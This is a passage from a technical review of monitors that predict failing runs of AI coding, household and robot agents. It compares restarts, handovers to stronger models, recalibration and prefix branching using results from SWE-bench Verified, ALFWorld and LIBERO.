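The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An attempt succeeds if the agent's code passes the tests for that issue. Wang and colleagues recorded 11 runs per issue, each with at most 100 steps. They trained the monitor on 350 issues, kept 50 for validation and tested it on 100.

The monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the issue, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code. Wang and colleagues trained it partly on the final result of each run. Since one label at the end of a long run gives little guidance about the middle steps, they also replayed the agent's commands and measured how many of the tests the fix should repair were already passing. They also paired successful and failed runs on the same issue, at similar stages, and trained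 the monitor to rank the successful one higher.

The alarm combines the monitor's prediction, its estimate of progress and the share of the step limit already used. It fires only after several high scores, and never during the first 20 steps. Wang and colleagues capped the false-alarm rate, at 5% or 25% for example, and chose the rule that caught the most failures within that cap. They tuned this rule on the test runs, but tuning and testing on separate issues gave nearly the same results.

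### Two ways to restart

Both restarts begin with the original code and an empty conversation. A cold restart gives the agent nothing else. The alternative also gives it a command for inspecting, applying or removing the interrupted run's edits. None of the edits are applied at first, and the instructions warn that they may be correct, incomplete or misguided.

With the 25% budget, the alarm fired on 194 of the 500 test runs of Qwen3.6-27B. The published percentages imply the following counts.

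| | Failures recovered (of 114) | Successes lost (of 80) | Successes among the 194 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restart | – | – | 80 |
| Cold restart | 23 | 22 | 81 |
| Restart with earlier edits | 33 | 7 | 106 |

The difference between 81 and 106 must come from the intervention, because both restarts followed the same alarms on the same runs. The monitor's AUC, detection rate and false-alarm rate were the same for both restarts, so no detection score could have predicted which would work better. The offered edits mattered most after false alarms, when they let the agent resume work that had been going well.

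The intervention includes a delay as well as the edits. After an alarm, the interrupted run continues until it makes another edit and then goes five steps without editing. When Wang and colleagues stopped the run immediately, the restart lost 15 of the 80 successes instead of 7, so part of the benefit came from letting the agent finish what it was doing.

This extra work uses tokens. The table shows each agent's success rate and, in brackets, the net increase in tokens over a single run.

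| Agent | Alone | False-alarm budget | Cold restart | Restart with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 10% | 50.8% (+12.1%) | 52.2% (+36.9%) |
| | | 25% | 49.8% (+12.1%) | 52.0% (+39.2%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 10% | 67.2% (+17.8%) | 69.8% (+30.3%) |
| | | 25% | 66.8% (+18.2%) | 71.8% (+43.8%) |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 10% | 64.0% (+7.2%) | 65.2% (+20.5%) |
| | | 25% | 63.6% (+9.8%) | 65.2% (+36.9%) |

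The best operating point also depends on the kind of restart. For Qwen3.6-27B, loosening the budget from 10% to 25% raised the detection rate from 45.5% to 68.3%. The gain from restarting with edits grew from 3.2 to 5.2 points, while the gain from cold restarts shrank from 0.6 to 0.2 points.

For Qwen3.6-27B, the advantage over cold restarts is statistically significant at both budgets. For the other two agents, it is 1.2 to 2.2 points and could be due to chance, although it is significant when all three are pooled. These tests treat the 500 runs as independent, but they are five runs on each of 100 issues, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the agent would achieve more by spending the same extra tokens on complete second attempts and choosing between the results.

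The experiments also compared restarts with written feedback from SWE-PRM, a system by Gandhi and colleagues in which a stronger model, here Claude Sonnet 4, spots an agent's mistakes and sends it advice. SWE-PRM raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2, turning 24 of the larger model's failures into successes and 40 of its successes into failures. Neither change in success rate is quite significant (p = 0.050 and 0.060). The pattern fits the balance between recoveries and disruptions, since a stronger agent has more successes to lose.

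### Hard issues and bad runs

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, point out that an agent may fail because the issue is hard, because its model is weak, or because that attempt went badly. A cold restart with the same model has a good chance of succeeding only in the last case.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary agent that solves easy issues 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time. In 500 attempts at each kind, it fails 450 times on hard issues and 50 times on easy ones. An alarm that fires on every hard issue catches 90% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate, and its AUC is 0.90. But restarting those 500 runs recovers 45 of the 450 failures and loses 45 of the 50 successes, so there is no net gain. An alarm that fires only on the 50 failures on easy issues misses 90% of all failures, but restarting those runs recovers 45 of them and loses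 no successes.

| Alarm fires on | AUC | Recovered | Lost | Net change per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs on hard issues | 0.90 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Failing runs on easy issues | 0.55 | 45 | 0 | +45 |

Real monitors for coding agents appear to be closer to the first row. Shi and Assunção trained simple text classifiers on partial runs of seven models on SWE-bench Verified, and the classifiers had an AUC of about 0.62. A score that recorded only how many other models had failed the issue had an AUC of 0.92. The classifiers' scores added nothing measurable to predictions based on the issue's difficulty and which model was running. In more than 99% of the pairs used to compute the AUC, the two runs were on different issues, so a monitor could do well just by recognising hard issues.

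Shi and Assunção see Wang and colleagues' 0.2-point gain as consistent with this explanation, and the counts support them. If an alarm mostly picks out hard issues, a fresh attempt should succeed about as often as the interrupted one would have, and the totals were 81 and 80. The link is not certain, because the monitor may have caught some bad runs by the other two agents. Wang and colleagues trained it to compare runs on the same issue, and cold restarts gained those agents 1.4 to 2.6 points.

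A direct test needs several attempts at the same issue. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and agent software. They calculated a within-task AUC, which compares successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same issue. After 20,000 tokens, it was about 0.50 for every monitor they tried, which is no better than guessing. By contrast, a score based only on how often the agent had solved an issue in other attempts had an ordinary AUC of 0.97. For one of the four combinations, the within-task AUC rose to 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, but by then only 23% of runs were still going.

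The result is weaker evidence against well-trained monitors than it may seem, because Srinivasan and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' monitor without training it on intermediate test results. Their version could barely rank runs on different issues either, with an ordinary AUC between 0.47 and 0.52.

Restarts can still help when the timing is right. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restored 47 failed runs of Qwen3.6-27B to many intermediate points and let the agent continue repeatedly from each one, to find where its chance of success had fallen below that of a fresh attempt with the remaining steps. Of 240 real restarts at such points, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. They calculated that restarting where a language model located the first mistake would have lowered the success rate, partly because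 some of the models used as judges also reported mistakes in most successful runs.

Each run needed about 331 continuations, which is too many for a practical monitor, but the method can measure what a good alarm could achieve. Restarts also had limited room to help, because the agent solved 77 of the 150 issues in all eight attempts and 28 in none. The restarts came from 21 issues with mixed results, where Shen and colleagues estimate that well-timed restarts would raise success from 44% to 57%. This would be a gain of about 2 points across all 150 issues.

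### Restarts on a shared budget

Wang and colleagues gave each restarted agent a fresh budget. Srinivasan and colleagues instead made the interrupted run and its replacement share one budget of 75,000 tokens. They used recorded attempts to estimate the effect of restarting after 20,000 tokens, which left 55,000 for the replacement. With one combination of model and software, uninterrupted runs succeeded 28.7% of the time. Restarting the half that the monitor scored lowest reduced this to 20.7%, and restarting the same number at random reduced it to 18.7%.

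A researcher who compared the monitor only with random restarts would report a gain of 2 points and miss the loss of 8. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute 1.75 of those 2 points to restarting on harder issues, where there was less success to lose, and only about 0.24 to picking the worse attempts at a given issue. In 216 of 224 combinations of settings, continuing was at least as successful as restarting and cost no more, and was strictly better on one of the two measures.

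Jain and Vedam studied an even simpler policy that replaced the monitor with a fixed limit on the number of model calls. Their 194 runs covered 19 issues from SymPy, a mathematics library. They began with seven issues, two models and five attempts each, with up to 30 calls per attempt. After every action, they checked the agent's code with tests hidden from the agent, which showed when each attempt first solved the issue. They used these results to calculate what would have happened if the agent had started again after a given number of calls.

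For GPT-5.6 Luna, the best limit was 16 calls, which raised the success rate from 82.86% to 85.14%. The whole gain came from restarting one failed attempt. Luna solved five of the seven issues in every attempt by call 16 and never solved the sixth. On the seventh, four of the five attempts succeeded early, and the other had not succeeded by call 16. Replacing that attempt with a fresh one, which had a four-in-five chance of success, adds 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5 to the average, or 2.29 points before the success rates are rounded.

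With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same limit lowered success by 42.29 points, from 68.57% to 26.29%. DeepSeek worked more slowly, so the limit cut off many attempts that would have succeeded. Luna's gain also disappeared on new issues. Luna solved seven of them by call 15 in every attempt, so there was nothing to restart. On five harder ones, only one of 25 attempts succeeded, at call 23, and the limit would have stopped it. Over all 19 issues, the limit lowered Luna's success rate by 0.21 points.

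Jain and Vedam also estimated what a perfect alarm at call 16 would have gained. The estimate was zero for DeepSeek, and for Luna on the 12 new issues, because no failing run in these records had a replacement that could finish in the remaining calls.

Jain and Vedam also tried a partial restart on four hard issues. After three invalid tool calls in a row, an agent started a new conversation but kept its edited files. This removed the error that had ended 18 of 20 ordinary runs, but the agent solved the issue in none of 20 runs, compared with one of 20 without the reset, and the average cost rose by 57%. The results may differ from Wang and colleagues' partly because their agents could leave out the old edits, while these agents restarted with them in place. But Jain and Vedam's issues were also so hard that there were few successes for a restart to recover.

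### An audit that can abstain

Jain and Vedam propose an audit that an operator can use to check which action a few recorded runs per issue support. For a given model, issue and moment, it returns "restart", "continue" or "abstain". It compares the success rate of attempts that were still running at that moment and then continued with the success rate of fresh attempts that finished within the remaining calls. The audit puts a confidence interval around each rate and recommends an action only if the intervals don't overlap. It widens the intervals to account for the number of comparisons, keeping the chance of any wrong recommendation below 5%.

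They applied the audit to 130 of their runs at six moments, which gave 156 comparisons. The audit abstained in all 103 comparisons where at least one attempt was still running.

With only five attempts on each side, the audit had to abstain. Even if all five fresh attempts at an issue succeeded and all five continued attempts failed, Jain and Vedam's formula would give an interval of 15% to 100% for restarting and 0% to 85% for continuing. Because these intervals overlap, the audit would still abstain. It would need at least 14 attempts on each side to detect even this difference. Jain and Vedam acknowledge that five attempts are too few for this method.

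The 103 abstentions show that a handful of runs per issue can't justify an automatic rule for each issue by this standard. They aren't evidence that restarting and continuing are equally good, or that continuing is safer, so an operator who lets the agent continue after an abstention is following a default. They also don't cast doubt on the 42-point loss, which is an average over seven issues with a 95% interval from 18 to 69 points. The audit considered only the issue and the number of calls, so it did not test whether a monitor that reads the agent's work could make better decisions.

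### When the only response is to stop

Detection quality matters more directly when an alarm just ends the run. Stopping a run that will fail always saves its remaining tokens, regardless of how a replacement would do. Wang and colleagues compared three monitors on Qwen3.6-27B, each with a 5% limit on false alarms: their own, an adapted version of AgentStop, and one that used only the length of the run. AgentStop, by Pham and colleagues, uses token probabilities, token counts and repeated steps.

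| Monitor | Failures caught | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' monitor | 30.5% | 20.4% |
| Adapted AgentStop | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Run length alone | 19.8% | 11.4% |

Here the better detector was clearly more useful, but timing also mattered. On Qwen3.5-9B, all three monitors caught about 35% of failures, but Wang and colleagues' monitor saved 15.7% of tokens, compared with about 10% to 11% for the others, because it fired earlier. Failing agents often use many tokens long after they have lost any chance of success. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the error became unrecoverable.

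Under the 5% budget, stopping still lost Qwen3.6-27B 16 of its 333 successes, which lowered its success rate from 66.6% to 63.4%. Losing some successes is easier to accept for an agent that usually fails. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from readable rules, which can combine signs such as a repeated action and a failed tool call. With a small coding agent, it saved 34.5% of tokens and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%, while stopping 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded.

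Srinivasan and colleagues raise an objection to monitors that only stop runs. If such a monitor merely recognises hard issues, the operator could skip them before the agent uses any tokens. Wang and colleagues' monitor does seem to use information from the run, because hiding the agent's recent steps from it reduced the share of failures it caught from 30.5% to 22.8%. But 22.8% is still more than AgentStop caught, so much of the token saving may be possible without watching the agent work.

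### Resampling until a check passes

Wang and colleagues restarted each flagged run once. A system could instead retry until a check accepts the result, but wrong answers that pass the check would limit its accuracy. Suppose an agent solves an issue in 20% of attempts, and the check accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 20 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. The first accepted answer then has a 71% chance (20/28) of being correct, however many attempts the system allows. If the agent solves the issue in only 2% of attempts, that chance falls to 17%. Easy issues pass early, so later attempts go mostly to issues where an accepted answer is likely to be wrong.

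Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect on short programming exercises in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They accepted answers that passed each exercise's standard tests, then used a larger set of tests to find out which accepted answers were correct. Accepted answers from weaker models were wrong more often, and even with unlimited resampling, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. With a penalty for wrong answers that passed the standard tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some models, a high enough penalty reduced it to zero.

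Those models are old, but better models do not remove the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. The two findings are compatible, because a stronger model can make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to spot. The paper recommends remeasuring a check's error rates whenever the model changes. It also found that adding language models as judges can make wrong answers more likely to pass if the judges share blind spots.

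The same ceiling applies if a system keeps restarting until its monitor raises no alarm, because the monitor then serves as the check that a run must pass. At the 25% budget, Wang and colleagues' monitor raised no alarm on about 32% of failing runs and 76% of successful ones. If those rates held for an issue that the agent solves one time in ten, repeated restarts would end with a correct fix only about 21% of the time.

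## Handing over to a stronger model

Restarting a run with the same model won't help if the task is too hard for that model. A stronger model might still succeed, so some systems start each task with a cheap model and hand the run to an expensive one when a monitor's failure score gets too high. A stronger model can also check a single tool call and then return control, but this section covers handovers that last for the rest of the run. Such a handover helps only if the stronger model can still finish the task, which can't be determined from the cheap model's risk of failure alone.

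In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states that have the same failure score, 0.82. A stronger agent would rescue the task in state A but fail in state B, so the best action is to hand over in A and quit in B. A rule based only on the score has to choose the same action in both.

In their experiments with household chores, success scores 1 point and failure −1. A handover deducts 0.05 points and each step 0.01, while quitting scores zero. The table applies these values to A and B, leaving out the step penalty, and adds a state C in which the stronger agent would succeed 40% of the time.

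| State | Continue | Hand over | Quit | Advantage of handing over | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: handover always succeeds | −0.64 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.59 | Hand over |
| B: handover never succeeds | −0.64 | −1.05 | 0 | −0.41 | Quit |
| C: handover succeeds 40% of the time | −0.64 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.39 | Quit |

If handing over and continuing are the only options, the operator should hand over whenever the advantage, the gain in expected utility over continuing, is positive. This rule can fail when quitting is also possible. In state C, handing over is better than continuing, but quitting is better than both, so the operator has to compare all three.

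### Uplift modelling and learning to defer

Marketing analysts faced the same problem when choosing which customers to contact. *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (Radcliffe and Surry, 2011) defines uplift as a customer's chance of buying after an offer minus the chance of buying without one. Radcliffe and Surry first outlined their method in 1999, in response to models that predicted only who would buy after a mailing.

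They describe a mailing by US Bank that was profitable when it went to every existing customer. When the bank mailed only the 30% whom a conventional model ranked highest, it gained almost no extra sales, because those people would have bought anyway. Mailing a different 30%, chosen by an uplift model, produced 90% of the extra sales gained by mailing everyone. In another case, a phone company's campaign to keep customers raised the share who left from 9% to 10%. Contacting only the 30% whom an uplift model selected brought that share below 8%.

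These are commercial success stories from the method's inventors, and they don't show that predicting uplift is always better. The bank's conventional model predicted purchases after a mailing, whereas Fernández-Loría and Provost's successful model predicted purchases without an advertisement, which is closer to what a failure monitor does.

Research on learning to defer applies a similar idea to a model that can pass a case to someone else. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a skin-cancer model that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If a doctor is even less accurate on these cases, the model should still make the prediction itself. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally bad and deferring carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer when the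 expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

Each case in these examples needs one decision, whereas an agent may need a new one after every step. The stronger model's chance of success can also change during the run.

### When a risk score is enough

Zhang and colleagues call a score sufficient for control if, for each value of the score, some action is best in every state with that value. For a choice between intervening and continuing, the score only has to distinguish states where the advantage is positive from those where it is negative. States where the two actions are equally good can have any score.

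If states A and B are equally common, their shared score is not sufficient for choosing the best action in each. Handing over in both has an average value of −0.05, so the best rule based on the score is to quit in both, for a value of zero. An operator who could tell the states apart would hand over in A and quit in B, for an average of 0.475. Relying on the score therefore loses an average of 0.475 points per state, even if it estimates the failure risk perfectly.

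As with restarts, a risk score can be enough when the stronger model is about equally reliable on every case. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for pairs of classifiers. Handing over the cases where the first model is least confident is optimal if ranking cases by its confidence gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This condition holds if the second model has the same error rate on every case. It can fail if the second model is a specialist, because the first model may be unsure about the cases that the specialist handles badly.

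Recalibrating a score doesn't help to separate A from B. Recalibration replaces a score g with f(g), where f is a function that makes the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose that f is continuous and always turns a higher score into a higher number. For any threshold t:

1. If g is greater than t, then f(g) is greater than f(t).
2. If g is at most t, then f(g) is at most f(t).
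3. Intervening when f(g) exceeds f(t) therefore selects exactly the same states as intervening when g exceeds t.

Every threshold rule on the old score has an identical rule on the new one. The reverse is also true, because any threshold on the new scale either equals f(t) for some t or lies outside the range of f, in which case the rule always or never intervenes. The best result a threshold can achieve is therefore unchanged. The same argument applies to each threshold when there are two thresholds and three actions.

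Recalibration still matters to an operator who keeps the same numerical threshold or uses the probabilities in a cost formula. For example, Vasudev and colleagues kept their threshold at 0.6, so recalibration changed how often their critic intervened.

Zhang and colleagues also tested recalibration, choosing new thresholds afterwards. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, cut the calibration error of an agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret, the average gap between the best action and the chosen one, stayed at 0.318. A separate failure score had a calibration error of 0.060 before any adjustment, yet its regret was higher, at 0.358. Isotonic regression, another recalibration method, raised that regret to 0.462. The proof doesn't cover this method because it can give different scores the same value.

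### Trying every action from the same state

To train a monitor on the advantage of an intervention, a developer needs to know what would have happened under actions that the agent didn't take. Zhang and colleagues obtain this by prefix branching, which restores a run to one moment and plays out each possible action from there:

1. Let the agent attempt a task, and choose some moments at which a monitor might intervene.
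2. Replay the run up to one of those moments.
3. Check that the replay matches the original step by step, and discard it if it doesn't.
4. From the restored state, let the agent continue, and separately hand the task to the stronger agent. Quitting needs no run because its value is already known.
5. Record the utility of each action.
6. Train a model to predict these utilities from what was visible before the branches separated.

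The trained controller reads 26 features, such as the step number, the type of the last action and the agent's stated confidence, and chooses an action in 1.4 milliseconds. It never tries out alternatives in live use.

Branching removes a weakness of Vasudev and colleagues' comparison, in which the runs with and without the critic could differ before any alarm. Chance can still affect what happens after the branches separate. When Zhang and colleagues repeated both continuations five times from 72 states, the best action changed in only three of them. These were short household tasks in a text simulation, so the result may not hold for coding agents, whose repeated runs vary a good deal.

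Collecting both continuations took about 2.1 times as long as collecting one. Branching from the middle of runs was slower because each replay had to start from the beginning, and one set of 20 training, 10 validation and 20 test tasks took between 4 and 17 hours. Collection may take less time if a developer branches selectively. In a separate experiment with four possible actions, running only the quarter of the additional branches where the predictions were most uncertain kept 92% of the improvement over failure-triggered handover, compared with 79% for a quarter chosen at random.

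The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. A program can reset a simulated kitchen, and researchers have also branched robot runs, but an email that a real customer has read can't be undone. A developer of a customer-service agent would therefore need a realistic simulation, and the accuracy of the measured advantages would depend on how closely the simulated customers behaved like real ones.

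### Changing only what the monitor predicts

Zhang and colleagues used branching to test whether failure labels caused bad decisions. Their agents used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld, the household simulation Vasudev and colleagues used. The expert was the simulation's built-in planner, which took over until it finished the chore or reached the limit of 20 steps. Handing over and quitting were each best in almost half of the high-risk states, so the ambiguity between A and B was common.

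In the main comparison, every monitor had the same features, model type and procedure for choosing two thresholds, and only the training label changed. The monitor in the last row of the table is an exception, because it predicts two values and needs a different rule for combining them. The main set covers 26 repetitions with different agents, tasks and random seeds. The other set has eight repetitions, with states spread evenly over each run.

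| What the monitor learns to predict | Regret, main set | Regret, states throughout the run |
|---|---|---|
| Failure if the agent continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Success of a handover | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of a handover | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of a handover | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utility of continuing and of a handover | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Replacing failure labels with the utility of a handover cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094 (the 95% interval for the reduction was 0.340 to 0.501). This is strong evidence that the label matters, since the monitors had the same information about each state. Using the advantage as the label worked slightly worse than using the utility of a handover, probably because a single difference can't show when quitting is better than both alternatives, as in state C.

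However, a sizeable part of the loss may come from poor thresholds. In a related comparison, the failure score had an AUC of 0.74 and a regret of 0.506, with thresholds chosen on only 4 to 20 states per repetition. When Zhang and colleagues used the test results themselves to choose the thresholds and the order of the actions, regret fell to 0.275. That figure is too optimistic for real use, but it shows that up to 0.231 of the regret did not come from information missing from the score. Better thresholds would not have closed the gap, though, because a controller that used the features directly had a regret of only 0.110.

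The planner also made the intervention unusually strong. In the set with states from throughout the run, always handing over had a regret of 0.263, slightly lower than the 0.286 of the standard failure-triggered rule. When the planner took some random steps, monitors trained on handover results kept their lead. When it stopped after two or three steps, no single label did better on average than failure; only the monitor that predicted both utilities did. These checks used just six repetitions per condition, but they suggest that predicting only the intervention's result works best when the intervention is strong.

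### A live test with GPT-5.4

The next experiment replaced the planner with GPT-5.4 and let the controllers act during 300 new ALFWorld tasks. After each step by the small agent, a controller could let it continue, hand the rest of the task to GPT-5.4, or quit. Zhang and colleagues trained the controllers on branches that used the same handover and froze them before the test.

| Policy | Handed over | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average utility |
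|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Hand over on predicted failure | 48.0% | 37.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on branches | 35.0% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 0.020 |
| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −0.010 |

The controller trained on branches solved 135 tasks with 105 handovers, while the failure-triggered rule solved 112 with 144. The controller also beat handing over every task, so it must have kept the small agent on some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed.

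The gain in average utility was 0.166, with a 95% interval of 0.153 to 0.176, based on six groups of 50 tasks. The paper gives no interval for the 7.7-point difference in success, but its standard error would be about 4 points if the two sets of results were independent. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both policies attempted the same tasks.

Quitting immediately scored −0.010, better than the failure-triggered rule and only 0.030 below the best controller. It compares this well because a failure subtracts as much from the score as a success adds. If failures were penalized only for the steps and handovers used, the same results would give the branch-trained controller 0.29 and the failure-triggered rule 0.21, so the controller's lead doesn't depend on the failure penalty. But an operator who accepts the original scoring has little reason to run this agent.

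Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from stopping at better times. They neither included a controller that could only continue or quit nor gave every policy the same number of handovers. They also did not rerun the training-label comparison with GPT-5.4, so the live result supports the approach as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

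### When the intervention adds little

The gains were much smaller on two question-answering benchmarks, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HotpotQA. On these, the same model answered again with the help of a calculation or a document search, instead of handing over to a stronger model.

| Benchmark | Regret with failure-triggered rule | Regret with controller trained on branches | Reduction (95% interval) |
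|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.423 | 0.394 | 0.029 (0.006 to 0.053) |
| HotpotQA | 0.436 | 0.417 | 0.019 (−0.020 to 0.061) |

Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations. The second answer may be too weak for it to matter when it is requested, or the failure score may already contain most of the information needed to decide. To investigate, they replaced the second answer with one that was always correct and retrained the controllers. With one fixed type of controller, the gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, while the gain on HotpotQA rose only from 0.043 to 0.052. They think this suggests that the weak second answer limited the gain on GSM8K, and that the failure score was more adequate on HotpotQA.

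The test can't confirm either explanation, as they point out, because when an intervention always succeeds, the true failure risk is all a controller needs to decide when to intervene. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, so continuing with a failure risk of p has an expected score of (1 − p) − 0.5p, or 1 − 1.5p. Intervening always scores 0.9, after a deduction of 0.1. The best rule is to intervene whenever p is above 1/15, or about 7%. Any difference between the controllers must come from how well they estimate that risk and act on it.

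Zhang and colleagues say their strong results are concentrated on ALFWorld. An earlier version of the paper included a result about repairs by another model, but they removed it because the failure-triggered baseline had not followed their usual procedure.

### Where failure risk works well

Failure risk can be a good basis for deciding when to hand over if the stronger model is reliable on most of the tasks that the weaker one fails. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a desktop computer. Its monitor compares the small model's internal activity with its activity in earlier successful and failed runs, and hands over to Claude Opus 5 when the current activity is more like that in the failed runs.

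With four small models, this system solved 6.55 to 11.94 percentage points more tasks than handing over the same share at random. The best result came with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which solved 37.4% of tasks alone. The system handed over 64% of tasks and solved 73.7% overall, about the same as Opus alone (72.9%), at 19% lower cost.

The monitor achieved this with modest detection scores. At the start of a task, its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 across the four small models. For individual steps, it was 0.61 and 0.58 for the two models with published figures. Vasudev and colleagues' critic had an AUC of 0.94 and still made agents worse. These AUCs aren't strictly comparable because the benchmarks and definitions of failure differ, but a mediocre monitor can be useful if the response to its alarms is powerful.

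Part of the gain came from the small model continuing to watch after a handover, when it can make Opus reconsider an action. Without this check, success with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was 67.9%, compared with 61.7% for random handovers. If the share of handovers was similar, choosing which tasks to hand over and when accounts for about 6 points of the 12-point gain.

Wang, Oh and colleagues prove that ranking tasks by risk at the outset gives the highest success for a fixed number of handovers, assuming, among other things, that the benefit of a handover never falls as the risk score rises. They note that this assumption may fail when both models struggle with the same tasks. Their results suggest that it roughly held here. The published percentages imply that Opus working alone solved about 70% of the tasks that the Qwen agent handed over and 78% of the others, so its success depended only weakly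 on which tasks the monitor chose. In the ALFWorld test, GPT-5.4 solved only 40% of tasks when it took over every time, so there were many more states where a high risk of failure did not mean that a handover would help.

### What the stronger model inherits

A handover's value also depends on what the stronger model receives. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models during coding tasks on SWE-bench Verified, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 and from GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol. They switched at seven preset points between the start and the middle of a typical run. The table averages over those points and covers only runs that lasted long enough for a switch.

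| What happens | Claude: issues solved | Claude: cost per issue | GPT: issues solved | GPT: cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model works alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model gets the full conversation and edited files | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Stronger model gets the edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Stronger model starts again from the original files | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
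| Stronger model works alone from the start | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

After a switch, a model normally receives the full conversation. With it, the stronger model recovered only 47% of its advantage over the weaker one for Claude and 36% for GPT. Removing the conversation helped in both families, and starting again from the original files helped most. For Claude, a fresh start was also much cheaper than continuing with the full conversation, even including the cost of the abandoned work. Ganz and colleagues did not rerun the fresh starts but assumed the same success rate as when the stronger model works alone, which is reasonable if the original files are fully restored.

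No monitor triggered the switches, so these averages include runs that were going well. A handover triggered by an alarm might recover more or less of the stronger model's advantage. The same alarm could also produce very different results depending on whether the stronger model inherits the conversation, so a controller trained on one form of handover may choose badly with another.

This is also a problem for methods that need less computation to learn when to hand over. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) avoid branching by running each model once from the start of a task. They point out that a "do not hand over" label is ambiguous, since the weaker model may not need help yet or the stronger one may be unable to provide it. When only the stronger model succeeds, another model reads the weaker model's failed run and marks roughly when a handover would have been useful and still in time.

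The method solved 45.5% of 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 12.7% for the small model (Qwen3.5-9B) and 50.7% for the large one (Qwen3.6-27B) working alone. By the paper's measure, it cost 28% less than using the large model throughout. The result shows that a developer can learn a useful rule without branching from every state. However, even when the large model could solve a task from the start, it might still have failed if it had taken over at the marked moment, after the small model had already made mistakes.

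Ordinary usage logs contain even less information, because they record only the result of the model that was used. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) uses such logs to learn which model to choose for each prompt. It estimates the missing results statistically and trains a rule to minimise regret. This avoids running every model, but the estimates depend on assumptions about why the earlier system chose one model over another, whereas branching measures the alternatives directly.

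## Robot alarms and the cost of a needless reset

A program can restore a coding agent's files in seconds, but after a robot abandons an attempt, a person may have to put the objects back by hand. A false alarm can therefore waste far more effort than the attempt it interrupts. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robot monitors' alarms were worth acting on given the effort of a reset. In its main experiments, where the robots failed on about one run in eight, none of the monitors clearly reduced the effort needed to complete a task, although most had good detection scores.

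Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied simulated robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Such models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The tasks came from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten object-handling tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. Of 1,562 recorded runs, 262 failed. The team saved the full state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps, then used prefix branching to play out 128,340 continuations. In 3,000 test replays, the arm retraced its recorded movements exactly.

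The main results come from 481 LIBERO-Plus variants per model, on which OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times and π0.5 failed 55 times. Each run had a limit of 220 steps.

### The last moment to respond

The recoverability horizon is the last moment in a run at which some available response can still rescue it. Let Q(t, a) be the chance that response a, started at step t, completes the task in the time left. Then

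horizon = the latest t at which the largest Q(t, a) is at least τ,

where τ is the chance of success that counts as recoverable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues mainly used τ = 0.5, with a cautious estimate of Q so that a few lucky continuations would not be enough. A moment with 16 continuations needs at least ten successes to pass. If no moment passes, the run has no horizon.

They compared two responses. One lets the model continue, with small random disturbances to the arm so that the continuations differ. The other is a fixed recovery script in which the arm pauses, lowers and opens its gripper if it was closed, and pulls back before the model resumes control. The script uses 20 or 30 of the remaining steps.

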